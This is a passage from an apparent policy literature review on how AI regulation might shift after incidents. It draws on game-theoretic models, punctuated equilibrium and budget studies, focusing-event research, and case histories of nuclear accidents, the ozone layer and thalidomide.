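*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a legal rule that can switch and then stay switched. The paper is a preprint about contract law under the EU's AI Act, and Bauer runs a compliance consultancy. The Act requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk AI systems. A client who buys AI-assisted work cannot easily see whether the supplier has kept staff who can do this. The supplier can credibly claim to have such staff by promising to pay a penalty if the work fails, provided courts will enforce a large enough penalty.

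In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that a contractual penalty is enforceable unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that courts might accept maintaining human backup as such an interest. The rule would then be circular, because backup is maintained only if courts already enforce large enough penalties. If clients can prove only half of all failures, the penalty must be at least twice the loss to compensate them on average. When courts enforce no more than the loss itself, the promised penalties are worth too little, nobody pays for backup staff, and courts see no interest to protect. That interest does exist if courts enforce four times the loss, since the promises are then worth enough to keep backup staff paid.

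In symbols:

next enforceable multiple = 1 + λF(m)

Here m is the multiple of the loss that the market expects courts to enforce, and λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation. F(m) is the share of cases in which a multiple of m is enough to make the promise work. It corresponds to F in Granovetter's riot model, with contracts in place of rioters.

Bauer's figures for England imply that λ is 3. If everyone expects a multiple of 1, none of the promises work (F = 0) and the multiple stays at 1. If everyone expects about 4, nearly all the promises work and the multiple stays near 4. The threshold is 1.77, where about a quarter of the promises work. Expectations above it rise to the permissive rule, and expectations below it fall to the compensation rule. Bauer calculates that only the compensation rule is stable in the United States and Austria.

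The permissive rule also depends on how hard it is to prove failures. Bauer measures this by the average multiple a case needs, which is 2.13 in the calibration for England. It would rise if, for example, suppliers and the people checking them relied on the same AI model and missed the same errors. As the average rises, the permissive position and the dividing line move closer together. At 3.05 they meet and vanish (a *fold*), and the enforceable multiple drops to 1. Courts could therefore keep the permissive rule as the average rose from 2.13 towards 3.05, then lose it suddenly at 3.05.

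Above 2.50, random changes in expectations favour plain compensation in the very long run. Even so, at 2.50 the permissive rule would still be expected to last about 6,300 periods at one of the noise levels Bauer considers. Its expected survival time falls below thirty periods only close to the fold, starting at a value between 2.83 and 3.01 that depends on the noise level.

A temporary shock can also destroy the permissive rule. Large penalties have little effect if suppliers cannot pay them, so suppose insurers withdraw cover and suppliers can pay less than 1.77 times the value of a contract. A withdrawal of one period has no lasting effect. If the withdrawal lasts longer, expectations fall below the dividing line after two periods if it sharply reduces what suppliers can pay, and after eight if they can still pay 1.76 times the value. Restoring the insurance after that does not restore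 the rule. This matches the support model, in which an incident had a permanent effect only if the pressure lasted long enough.

The model's main weakness is that Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The harm from being stuck with the stricter rule may also be small, because lawyers could write the obligation into the contract in another form. Bauer accepts that the loss cannot exceed the cost of doing so. Bauer verified part of the mathematics with proof-checking software, but not the location of the fold, and the software cannot check whether judges behave as the model describes.

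### Games in which users, developers and regulators copy success

Evolutionary game theory studies groups whose members copy whoever is doing well. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) applies it to users, developers, regulators and media commentators. Users either follow the commentators' advice on whether to adopt an AI product or never adopt it. Developers choose whether to pay extra to build safely, and regulators choose whether to pay for effective enforcement. Commentators either pay for an investigation or publish a poorly informed opinion.

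From time to time, each player compares payoffs with a random member of the same group. The chance of copying that member is:

1 / (1 + exp(−s(other's payoff − own payoff)))

The number s measures how strongly payoffs influence the decision to copy. Developers copy only developers and regulators copy only regulators, so the groups affect each other through payoffs. If users reject unsafe products, for example, unsafe developers lose sales and other developers stop copying them.

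If commentators investigate developers, safe development can spread without effective regulators. For this to happen, commentators must gain more in reputation from investigating than it costs them, and a sale must be worth more than the cost of safety. Regulators then stop enforcing because there are no violations to catch. If commentators investigate regulators instead, two further conditions must hold for everyone to behave well. Regulators must gain more from AI adoption than enforcement costs them, and the fine for unsafe development must exceed the cost of safety.

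Even when all the conditions for the good state hold, a second state is also stable if unsafe AI harms its users. In this state, users don't adopt AI, developers don't make it safe, regulators don't enforce the rules, and nobody investigates. It is stable because a developer who switches to safe products has no customers, and a regulator who starts enforcing has no market to police.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model repeated interactions between users and developers, and define trust as users checking less often. The model does not include regulators as players, but developers pay a fixed penalty when users adopt an unsafe product. Universal adoption of safe AI is stable if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. However, if unsafe AI harms users, a market with only unsafe products and no users is stable at any penalty, because developers pay only when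 someone adopts their product. A government could therefore enforce a large enough penalty and still see no improvement if users had already left. In practice, the penalty would also have to be larger than the model suggests, because inspectors would miss some violations. If they catch one in five, the fine needs to be five times as high to have the same effect.

The same model can produce cycles in which safe development repeatedly rises and falls. In one simulation, Bashir and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, so the penalty alone was far too small to deter unsafe development. When checks cost little, vigilant users still drove developers to build safely. The cycles appeared when each check cost 0.5. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

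In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) modelled a market without a regulator and found that safe development can either rise and fall in cycles or collapse. Users in the model can pay for a reliable news source, follow a free one that guesses, or decide without either. Reliable reporting makes safe products profitable, but once most products are safe, users stop paying for it. Unsafe developers then take advantage of them, and reliable news becomes worth buying again. This cycle continued indefinitely when 50% of developers were safe at the start, but when 45% were, with everything else the same, all developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting AI.

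At another setting, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% led to collapse. Those calculations assume infinitely large populations. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, some of whom occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the population escaped the collapsed state. How much people experiment therefore partly determines whether the collapse is permanent.

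The cycles show that an improvement after an incident may be temporary, even if it first looks like a lasting change. Investigation and safe development can rise steeply and then decline without any repeal or lobbying, because vigilance seems unnecessary when development is safe.

The three games provide less independent support for each other than they seem to, because they share several authors and use much the same copying rule. No player can change the law. In one game regulators can enforce more or less, but the fine is fixed, so the results concern compliance with a regime, not its replacement. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small changes in regulation may have large, path-dependent effects, but it presents this as a reason for more research, not as a result.

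### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule can make products less safe even if everyone obeys it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The developer chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

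In the simplest version, with an equal split and all other parameters set to 1, the profits are:

developer: ½s₁ − s₀²
specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

s₀ is the safety the developer provides, and s₁ is the safety of the final product. With no rule, each company contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Suppose the government requires the final product to reach 0.49 but holds only the specialist to that rule. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost zero, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

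The loss of safety can be much larger. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule at all, and a minimum of 0.38 makes it 24% less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs take this form and both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum on the specialist reduces safety however the revenue is split.

Safety minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this with an informal agreement, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by cutting its own contribution, which the law prevents.

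The model shows that a hasty legislature should avoid setting a low safety minimum for only the company that sells the final product. After an accident with hospital software, for example, that company would be the obvious target, and a low minimum might be the easiest to pass. The mistake could also be hard to correct. Under minimums of 0.3 for the developer and 0.6 for the final product, safety would be higher than with no rule, but the developer would earn only 0.21, so it would have a reason to defend the weak rule, under which it earns 0.245. The model does not show that hasty rules are worse than slow ones, because the companies play the game once and there is no deadline.

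California's and New York's frontier AI laws place duties on developers, so they do not fit the pattern of regulation that backfires. The result also depends on customers paying for safety, because a developer that would not have spent money on safety anyway cannot reduce that spending.

### What it would take to test the models

None of these papers fits its model to a record of regime changes. Lai and colleagues say their parameters need to be calibrated against repeated surveys or social-media data before anyone uses them for prediction. The evolutionary games and Laufer and colleagues' game use invented payoffs. Bauer comes closest, with values based partly on legal sources, but describes them as calibrated rather than estimated. England's distance of 0.92 from the fold therefore does not measure how secure any actual rule is.

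Models like these can still show that a mechanism is possible. The example from Laufer and colleagues, for instance, shows that a safety minimum can reduce safety even if everyone complies with it. But the models cannot show that the EU's or California's regime is near a threshold.

The choice of equation also determines some of the results in advance. A stable linear model like that of Lai and colleagues has only one resting point, so it cannot be bistable under any parameters, whereas Bauer's equation allows two. If a regime changed abruptly after an incident, either kind of model could probably fit the change. The linear model would have to assume that the Structure of the system had shifted, and Bauer's that the shock had pushed the regime across the threshold between its two resting points. If conditions later returned to what they had been before the incident, a linear system would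 go back to its earlier state, while a bistable one could stay in the new state. Testing this requires observations of a regime before, during and long after a shock, and the rules for frontier AI are too new for such observations to exist.

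## Statistical studies of policy change after shocks

Political scientists have long records for older areas of policy, such as government budgets, congressional hearings and the founding of agencies, some covering half a century. These records establish that policy often changes in jumps. It is much harder to establish that disasters cause the jumps, and a comparison of 85 countries found no link.

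### Punctuated equilibrium theory

The leading theory is *punctuated equilibrium*, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. In this theory, a policy changes little for years or decades and then changes a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that stay much the same for a very long time and then change quickly.

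The quiet periods exist because no legislature can attend to every issue at once. It leaves most to small groups of specialists, typically a committee, an agency and the companies they deal with. The specialists tend to share a favourable description of their subject, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy image. As long as most people accept that image, outsiders have little reason to get involved, and the specialists can answer complaints with small adjustments, a process known as negative feedback.

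The arrangement breaks down when critics persuade others to accept a different description of the issue and take it to a new *venue*, another body with the authority to decide it, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee. The new participants attract press coverage, which attracts more participants, creating a positive feedback loop.

Their best-known example is nuclear power in the United States. In the 1950s, most officials and journalists described it as cheap, modern energy. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Critics later described nuclear power as a danger to safety and the environment, and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees. Congress voted to break up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The accident at Three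 Mile Island happened in 1979, too late to have caused either change.

If the theory applies to AI, an incident could matter mainly because it gives a new body a reason to claim authority over AI. If an AI agent broke into a bank, for example, financial regulators would have a reason to get involved in an issue that technology committees had handled until then, and they might see it differently.

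### How pressure builds up

Jones and Baumgartner later emphasized *friction* more, meaning the difficulty of reaching a decision. A new law takes up time on a crowded agenda, and its supporters have to assemble a majority, often in two chambers. Legislators therefore tend to ignore a problem until the pressure to act is strong enough to overcome this friction, and then make up for the delay all at once.

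Suppose a safety law ought to tighten by one point a year as AI models improve, but legislators act only when the law is at least five points behind, and then they close the whole gap. The law stays the same for four years and changes by five points in the fifth, even though no accident has occurred.

Suppose an accident adds two points to the gap. If it happens in the first year after a reform, the gap grows from one point to three, and no new reform follows. If it happens in the third year, the gap grows from three points to five, and legislators immediately pass a five-point reform. Newspapers would probably credit the accident with the whole reform, although it added only two of the five points and brought the reform forward by two years.

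This model is much simpler than the bistable ones because legislators do not influence each other and there is only one rule for when they act. Ordinary delay can also produce an abrupt change after an incident, so such a change is weak evidence that a system has tipped from one stable state to another.

### Yearly changes in budgets

Researchers test the theory mainly on budgets, since governments publish them every year and amounts of money are easy to compare. They calculate the percentage change in each spending category from one year to the next, then pool the changes. If governments responded in proportion to many independent pressures, the pooled changes should roughly follow a bell curve.

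*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that budgets in every European and North American democracy it studied had far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve would predict, and too few moderate ones. Presidential and parliamentary systems both had this pattern. In most countries it was stronger for increases than for cuts, and it was weaker in local governments than in national ones.

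The usual measure of this shape is *kurtosis*. It is the average fourth power of the changes' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher number usually means that rare, extreme changes account for more of the variation.

Suppose one budget rises by 2% in 25 years and falls by 2% in another 25. A second budget stays the same for 48 years, rises by 10% once and falls by 10% once. Both have an average change of zero and a variance of 4, so a researcher who looked only at the variance would call them equally unstable. Their kurtosis is very different:

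first budget: 16 / 4² = 1
second budget: 400 / 4² = 25

The second budget's two large changes are each five standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, a change that large would occur about once in 1.7 million changes.

Two years out of fifty produce this result, so a single unusual year can greatly change the kurtosis of a short series. Many researchers now prefer *L-kurtosis*, which gives extreme values less weight and is more reliable in small samples. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

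The best statistical evidence for friction comes from comparing institutions within one country. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) did this for the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found progressively higher kurtosis in institutions where decisions were harder to make. For example, one legislator can introduce a bill, but passing a budget requires agreement among many. Since all the institutions in a country face the same events, differences in the number of shocks cannot easily explain the result. However, the comparison mixes counts of bills and laws with sums of money, and a subject that gets one new law a year can easily get three the next year by chance.

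High kurtosis alone is weak evidence about causes. Suppose yearly changes follow a bell curve in every spending programme, with a standard deviation of 2% in nine programmes out of ten and 20% in the tenth. In none of them does pressure for change build up and then suddenly release. Yet pooling all the programmes gives a kurtosis of about 25, the same as for the budget that changed only twice in fifty years. Disasters could also produce high kurtosis, because a few of them cause most of the damage. A government that spent in exact proportion to its losses would therefore make many small changes in spending and a few enormous ones.

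The mathematical form of the pattern is in some doubt. Jones and colleagues concluded that budget changes follow a power law, in which the number of changes above a given size falls by a constant factor whenever that size doubles, giving a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) warns that such graphs can mislead. Breunig and Jones had both worked on the 2009 study. The excess of tiny and huge changes does not depend on which curve fits best.

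Budgets also show only the policy changes that affect government spending. A law that makes AI companies publish their safety plans can change a regime a great deal but cost the government almost nothing, so it would hardly appear in this data.

### Birkland's focusing events

Budget series do not identify which jumps came after a disaster. The political scientist Thomas Birkland starts with disasters and then looks for a response. His book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, measuring attention mainly by congressional testimony and the amount of press coverage.

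*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one area or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to prepare a reassuring account. The event is only "potential" because it can meet all these conditions and still change nothing.

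Some AI incidents would not qualify. California's and New York's laws require developers to report critical incidents to the state, so officials may learn of one well before the public does, and the public may never learn of it. Harms such as a slow loss of jobs are not sudden enough.

Birkland found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. These events could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the debate while others tried to contain it. For example, a company whose tanker has run aground would rather the debate focus on the captain's mistakes than on the industry's safety standards.

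The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most useful part of this work. Seismologists and engineers had organised to seek a national programme to reduce earthquake damage, but no comparable group pressed for measures to prevent hurricane damage. Birkland's model, as presented in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, relates attention to news coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, the number of groups speaking up, and their attitudes to existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, which he attributes to there being more politics around earthquakes.

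The slides also summarise congressional testimony. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake spoke mostly about relief for its victims, while those who mentioned no particular event spoke mostly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which supports research and safer building. In testimony on hurricanes, relief was the main topic whether or not witnesses mentioned a particular storm. Even in earthquake policy, the better-organised field, a disaster drew attention to its victims, and specialists kept prevention on the agenda between disasters. This fits Kingdon's view that advocates have to prepare their proposals before a policy window opens.

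In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland looked for evidence that policymakers had discussed an event's causes and adopted measures that addressed them, since attention and even new laws do not prove that anyone learned from a disaster. He found such learning in some fields, including aviation security, but it was uneven, and hurricanes again produced less of it. He was more sceptical in a 2009 article, arguing that agencies often publish "lessons learned" reports so soon after a disaster that nobody could yet know whether the lessons are right or whether anyone will act on them. The equivalent for an AI incident would be a company's report, published a fortnight later, that lists new safeguards. The report would be evidence of a voluntary commitment, but someone would still have to check whether the safeguards work.

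### How long attention lasts

Most accounts of fading attention go back to the economist Anthony Downs, whose *Up and down with ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent for a short time and then fades, largely unsolved. In the first of five stages, the problem exists but few people notice it. In the second, the public becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost. Interest then declines gradually, and in the last stage the problem receives little attention, but usually more than before its discovery.

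*Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who says that coverage of mass shootings in the United States follows this course. Journalists move on unless new events hold their interest, and they struggle to build a story around consensus. If he is right, an AI incident that all parties condemn in the same terms could leave the news sooner than one they disagree about.

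Downs based the issue-attention cycle on impressions rather than on data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the US federal government by recording every time it founded, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. They counted 2,071 events in 16 policy areas. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, which contained between 29% of its events (natural resources) and 67% (environment). Public works peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. These peaks came either when public concern was highest or in the period just after.

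Activity continued after concern faded. New organisations were usually followed by replacements that dealt with similar problems or served the same people. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38% of events in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood note that an established agency has staff and clients with something to lose, so the second debate about a problem differs from the first. A burst of attention can therefore have lasting effects if it creates an organisation before the attention fades.

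They also report that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, but this figure is less secure. Their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. Dividing their counts by the actual number of years gives a mixed result for the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s:

| Policy area | Events per year before the peak decade | Events per year after it |
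|---|---:|---:|
| Defence | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Transportation | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Organisations are also an imperfect measure of policy. The Army Corps of Engineers became much more concerned with the environment without changing its structure significantly, so a count like this would miss the shift. Because the figures are for decades, they cannot be used to tell whether a government has three months or three years to act after an accident.

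### How often reform follows a disaster

The broadest test compares countries that suffered unusually bad disasters with countries that did not. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries that had reported their progress under a UN agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each country scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as setting up early warnings. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the disasters it suffered in 2007–2011. They measured the disasters by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to the country's own past.

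None of the four measures was associated with better policy. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after adjusting for income, type of disaster and starting score. For example, Chile and Japan both had losses far above their long-term averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the sample, while Japan's did not change, even though its losses included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

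This is good evidence against the idea that worse disasters reliably bring more reform. It is weaker evidence about single famous accidents, because the study adds up all of a country's disasters over several years. Governments score themselves, usually through the agencies responsible. The scores also cover disaster policy in general, so a country could create a strict regulator for one industry and barely change its score. Nohrstedt and colleagues validated the scores for only two countries, the ones with the largest improvements.

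In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that state legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. They found no significant effect on the number of laws tightening gun control, but Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws loosening it. An AI incident could likewise lead to weaker rules, for instance if legislators decided that the real danger was falling behind another country.

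Case studies often make the effects of disasters look more dramatic, partly because of how researchers choose the cases. In Nohrstedt and colleagues' sample, 74% of countries reported improvement over the period, so we would expect seven or eight of ten countries picked at random to do so. A study that found policy improvements in eight of ten countries after well-known disasters would therefore be weak evidence that the disasters had an effect. The choice of disasters can also bias the result, since some are famous partly because an important law followed them, while similar ones that led to nothing are forgotten.

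A fairer study would list every incident above a fixed size before looking at what governments did. It would also record how often rules changed in places and years without an incident. Without that comparison, it would attribute to accidents some reforms that were coming anyway, such as the one in the friction example that was due two years later.

Frontier AI rules are too recent for the budget researchers' methods. Five jurisdictions observed for four years would provide only 15 yearly changes, and the kurtosis of 15 numbers cannot exceed about 13, however abrupt the changes are. A study of incidents could begin sooner. Researchers could compile a list that includes forgotten incidents from the reports that developers must now file in California and, from January 2027, in New York, provided officials publish enough detail to judge how serious each incident was.

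## Past accidents in nuclear power, chemicals and medicines

Until someone compiles such a list, predictions of how governments will respond to an AI disaster have to rely on individual accidents in other fields. The famous ones are a biased sample, but studying them shows details that statistics on many disasters leave out, such as what the rules were beforehand and who had already drafted an alternative.

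| Event | Rules before | Main change | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | US companies had to show that a drug was safe | They also had to show that it worked | 3 months from the main US news story | Still in force |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A US regulator focused on licensing | Stricter training, inspection and emergency rules, plus an industry inspection body | 9 months for the industry body, years for the rest | Mostly still in place |
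| Ozone hole, 1985 | A treaty without limits on chemicals | Binding cuts in the chemicals | 28 months | Governments tightened the cuts |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Voluntary guidelines on warning other countries | Two binding conventions | 5 months | Still in force |
| Fukushima, 2011, worldwide | Voluntary safety reviews | A non-binding plan | 6 months | A binding amendment failed in 2015 |
| Fukushima, 2011, Germany | A new law letting reactors run longer | A law closing all reactors by 2022 | Under 4 months | Last reactors closed in 2023 |

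### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania, but control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. About 140,000 people still left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

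Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission and made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the regulator, but the Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, found that this reform had changed less than Congress intended. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* described the NRC as "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it did not give safety primary consideration. The NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, then license the next plant without solving it.

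After the accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for equipment and operator training, made plants report significant events immediately, and opened an operations centre staffed around the clock. It also expanded its 1977 resident inspector programme to put at least two inspectors at every plant. The companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. They had a strong motive to police each other because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Binding change took much longer to complete. When the NRC reviewed the Kemeny recommendations ten years after the accident, it reported substantial changes but was still working on some of the recommendations.

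Orders for new nuclear plants in the United States collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending their construction. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 from 1975 to 1978. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled 53. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* says that utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, because their finances were worsening and they expected lower demand. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* says that growth in US energy use fell from 7% a year to 1 or 2%.

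Utilities ordered no new reactors between 1979 and 2003, and they cancelled another 71. The accident probably contributed to those cancellations and may have prevented a recovery, but it cannot have caused the 95% fall that came before it. Utilities still finished many of the plants they were already building, so the number of operable reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

Other countries learned from the accident without signing a treaty. NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led To Sweeping And Permanent Changes* describes how France improved its control rooms and training, and how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in the UN system, brought forward its plans for teams to review plant safety. The teams began work in the early 1980s. They visited only by invitation, and their advice was not binding.

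### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. The Soviet Union did not officially notify the IAEA for two days. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Deputy Premier Boris Shcherbina blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident.

The IAEA's governing board ordered experts to draft two agreements on 21 May 1986, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The Early Notification Convention, which requires a country to warn others about a radioactive release that could cross borders, took effect a month later, and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect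 in February 1987. The Early Notification Convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The drafters could work so fast because much of the text already existed. In June 1982 a group of experts had recommended work on nuclear emergencies, which led to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines on reporting accidents, and they became the basis of the notification convention. When a journalist asked what difference the convention would have made in April, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

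The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2006) calls Chernobyl's influence on international nuclear law "decisive", which is fair for the law on emergencies. But the emergency conventions adopted after the accident do not cover accident prevention, as the General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Power Safety* pointed out to Congress. Some countries wanted mandatory safety standards with international inspections. The United States and many others objected that these would infringe national sovereignty and cost too much, and the United States also feared that countries would agree on standards weak enough for all of them to accept. Governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, but it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

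The same disagreement returned after March 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The IAEA proposed a plan within months, then weakened it in successive drafts, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). In September member states endorsed a twelve-area IAEA plan that left outside safety reviews voluntary. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011) reported that Germany and several other countries were unhappy with it, and that Canada predicted people would see it as "a timid response". Switzerland had repeatedly called for mandatory reviews, according to *Ten years on from Fukushima* (2021) by ENSI, the Swiss regulator. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention so that safety standards for new plants would also apply to old ones. That also failed because too many countries would have been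 unable to ratify it, the head of ENSI said in World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

Governments responded to Chernobyl and Fukushima more similarly than writers on AI often suggest. After Chernobyl in 1986, they agreed to binding treaties, including a duty to warn their neighbours, but refused binding safety inspections. After Fukushima in 2011, they refused binding inspections again and produced no new binding treaties, but the duty to warn already existed. An AI accident might likewise lead quickly to a treaty on reporting incidents while leaving each country free to decide how safe its own models have to be.

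### Germany and other phase-outs

In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens limited how much more electricity each German reactor could produce, so the last ones would close in the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in autumn 2010 by an average of twelve years. Three days after the tsunami at Fukushima, it suspended the extension, and on 30 June 2011 parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

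The accident in Japan had not made German reactors more dangerous, and Britain and France kept theirs. But Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, and Merkel's party faced an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, which it lost after almost 58 years in power there. Germany's decision to close its reactors was only partly an *abrupt regime change*, because the extension of their operating lives was less than a year old and the new closing date was close to the one implied by the 2002 law.

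The German decision has lasted. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government kept the last three reactors running only until April 2023. Several other countries have abandoned their phase-outs:

- Sweden held a referendum a year after Three Mile Island, and its parliament then set 2010 as the closing date. In 2010, with ten of the twelve reactors still running, parliament voted to allow replacements.
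- Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, when the Greens were in government, and repealed it in 2025.
- Japan's government announced in 2012 that it aimed to stop using nuclear power by the 2030s. Its successor dropped the goal, and reactors began to restart in 2015.

Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had closed all its reactors by 1990. Its voters blocked a revival in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The government did not approve a draft law to bring nuclear power back until 2025.

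Sweden and Belgium set closing dates for their reactors decades ahead, which gave later governments time to change their minds. Germany and Italy closed reactors early, and replacing them would have been very expensive. Physical closure may therefore lock in a policy more firmly than a law does, though four countries are too few to establish this. An AI company that withdraws a model can keep the files and start it again within hours, so a ban on a model would be easier to reverse than a reactor closure.

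### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured such a loss. Manufacturers fought further limits for years.

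Governments discussed ozone depletion through the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in a decade. Because the treaty system was already in place, diplomats could move straight to negotiating limits. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

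The ozone hole probably made the talks more urgent, but some researchers still thought unusual weather might have caused it. The flights over Antarctica that produced the strongest evidence against CFCs were under way in the month the treaty was signed. Governments strengthened the treaty as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries do so. The world has since eliminated about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1990.

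DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits and said that it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. This history does not fit the explanation sometimes given for the Montreal Protocol, that DuPont already had a profitable substitute. The prospect of rules encouraged companies to develop substitutes, and the substitutes made stricter rules easier to accept. This kind of positive feedback can make a change last. An AI equivalent might be a reliable safety test that companies develop because they expect a law to require one.

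### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects before and shortly after the company withdrew it in November 1961.

American law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe, under a 1938 act that followed a mass poisoning. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly rejected the evidence for thalidomide, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. But doctors gave it to patients in trials, and it is known to have harmed 17 American children.

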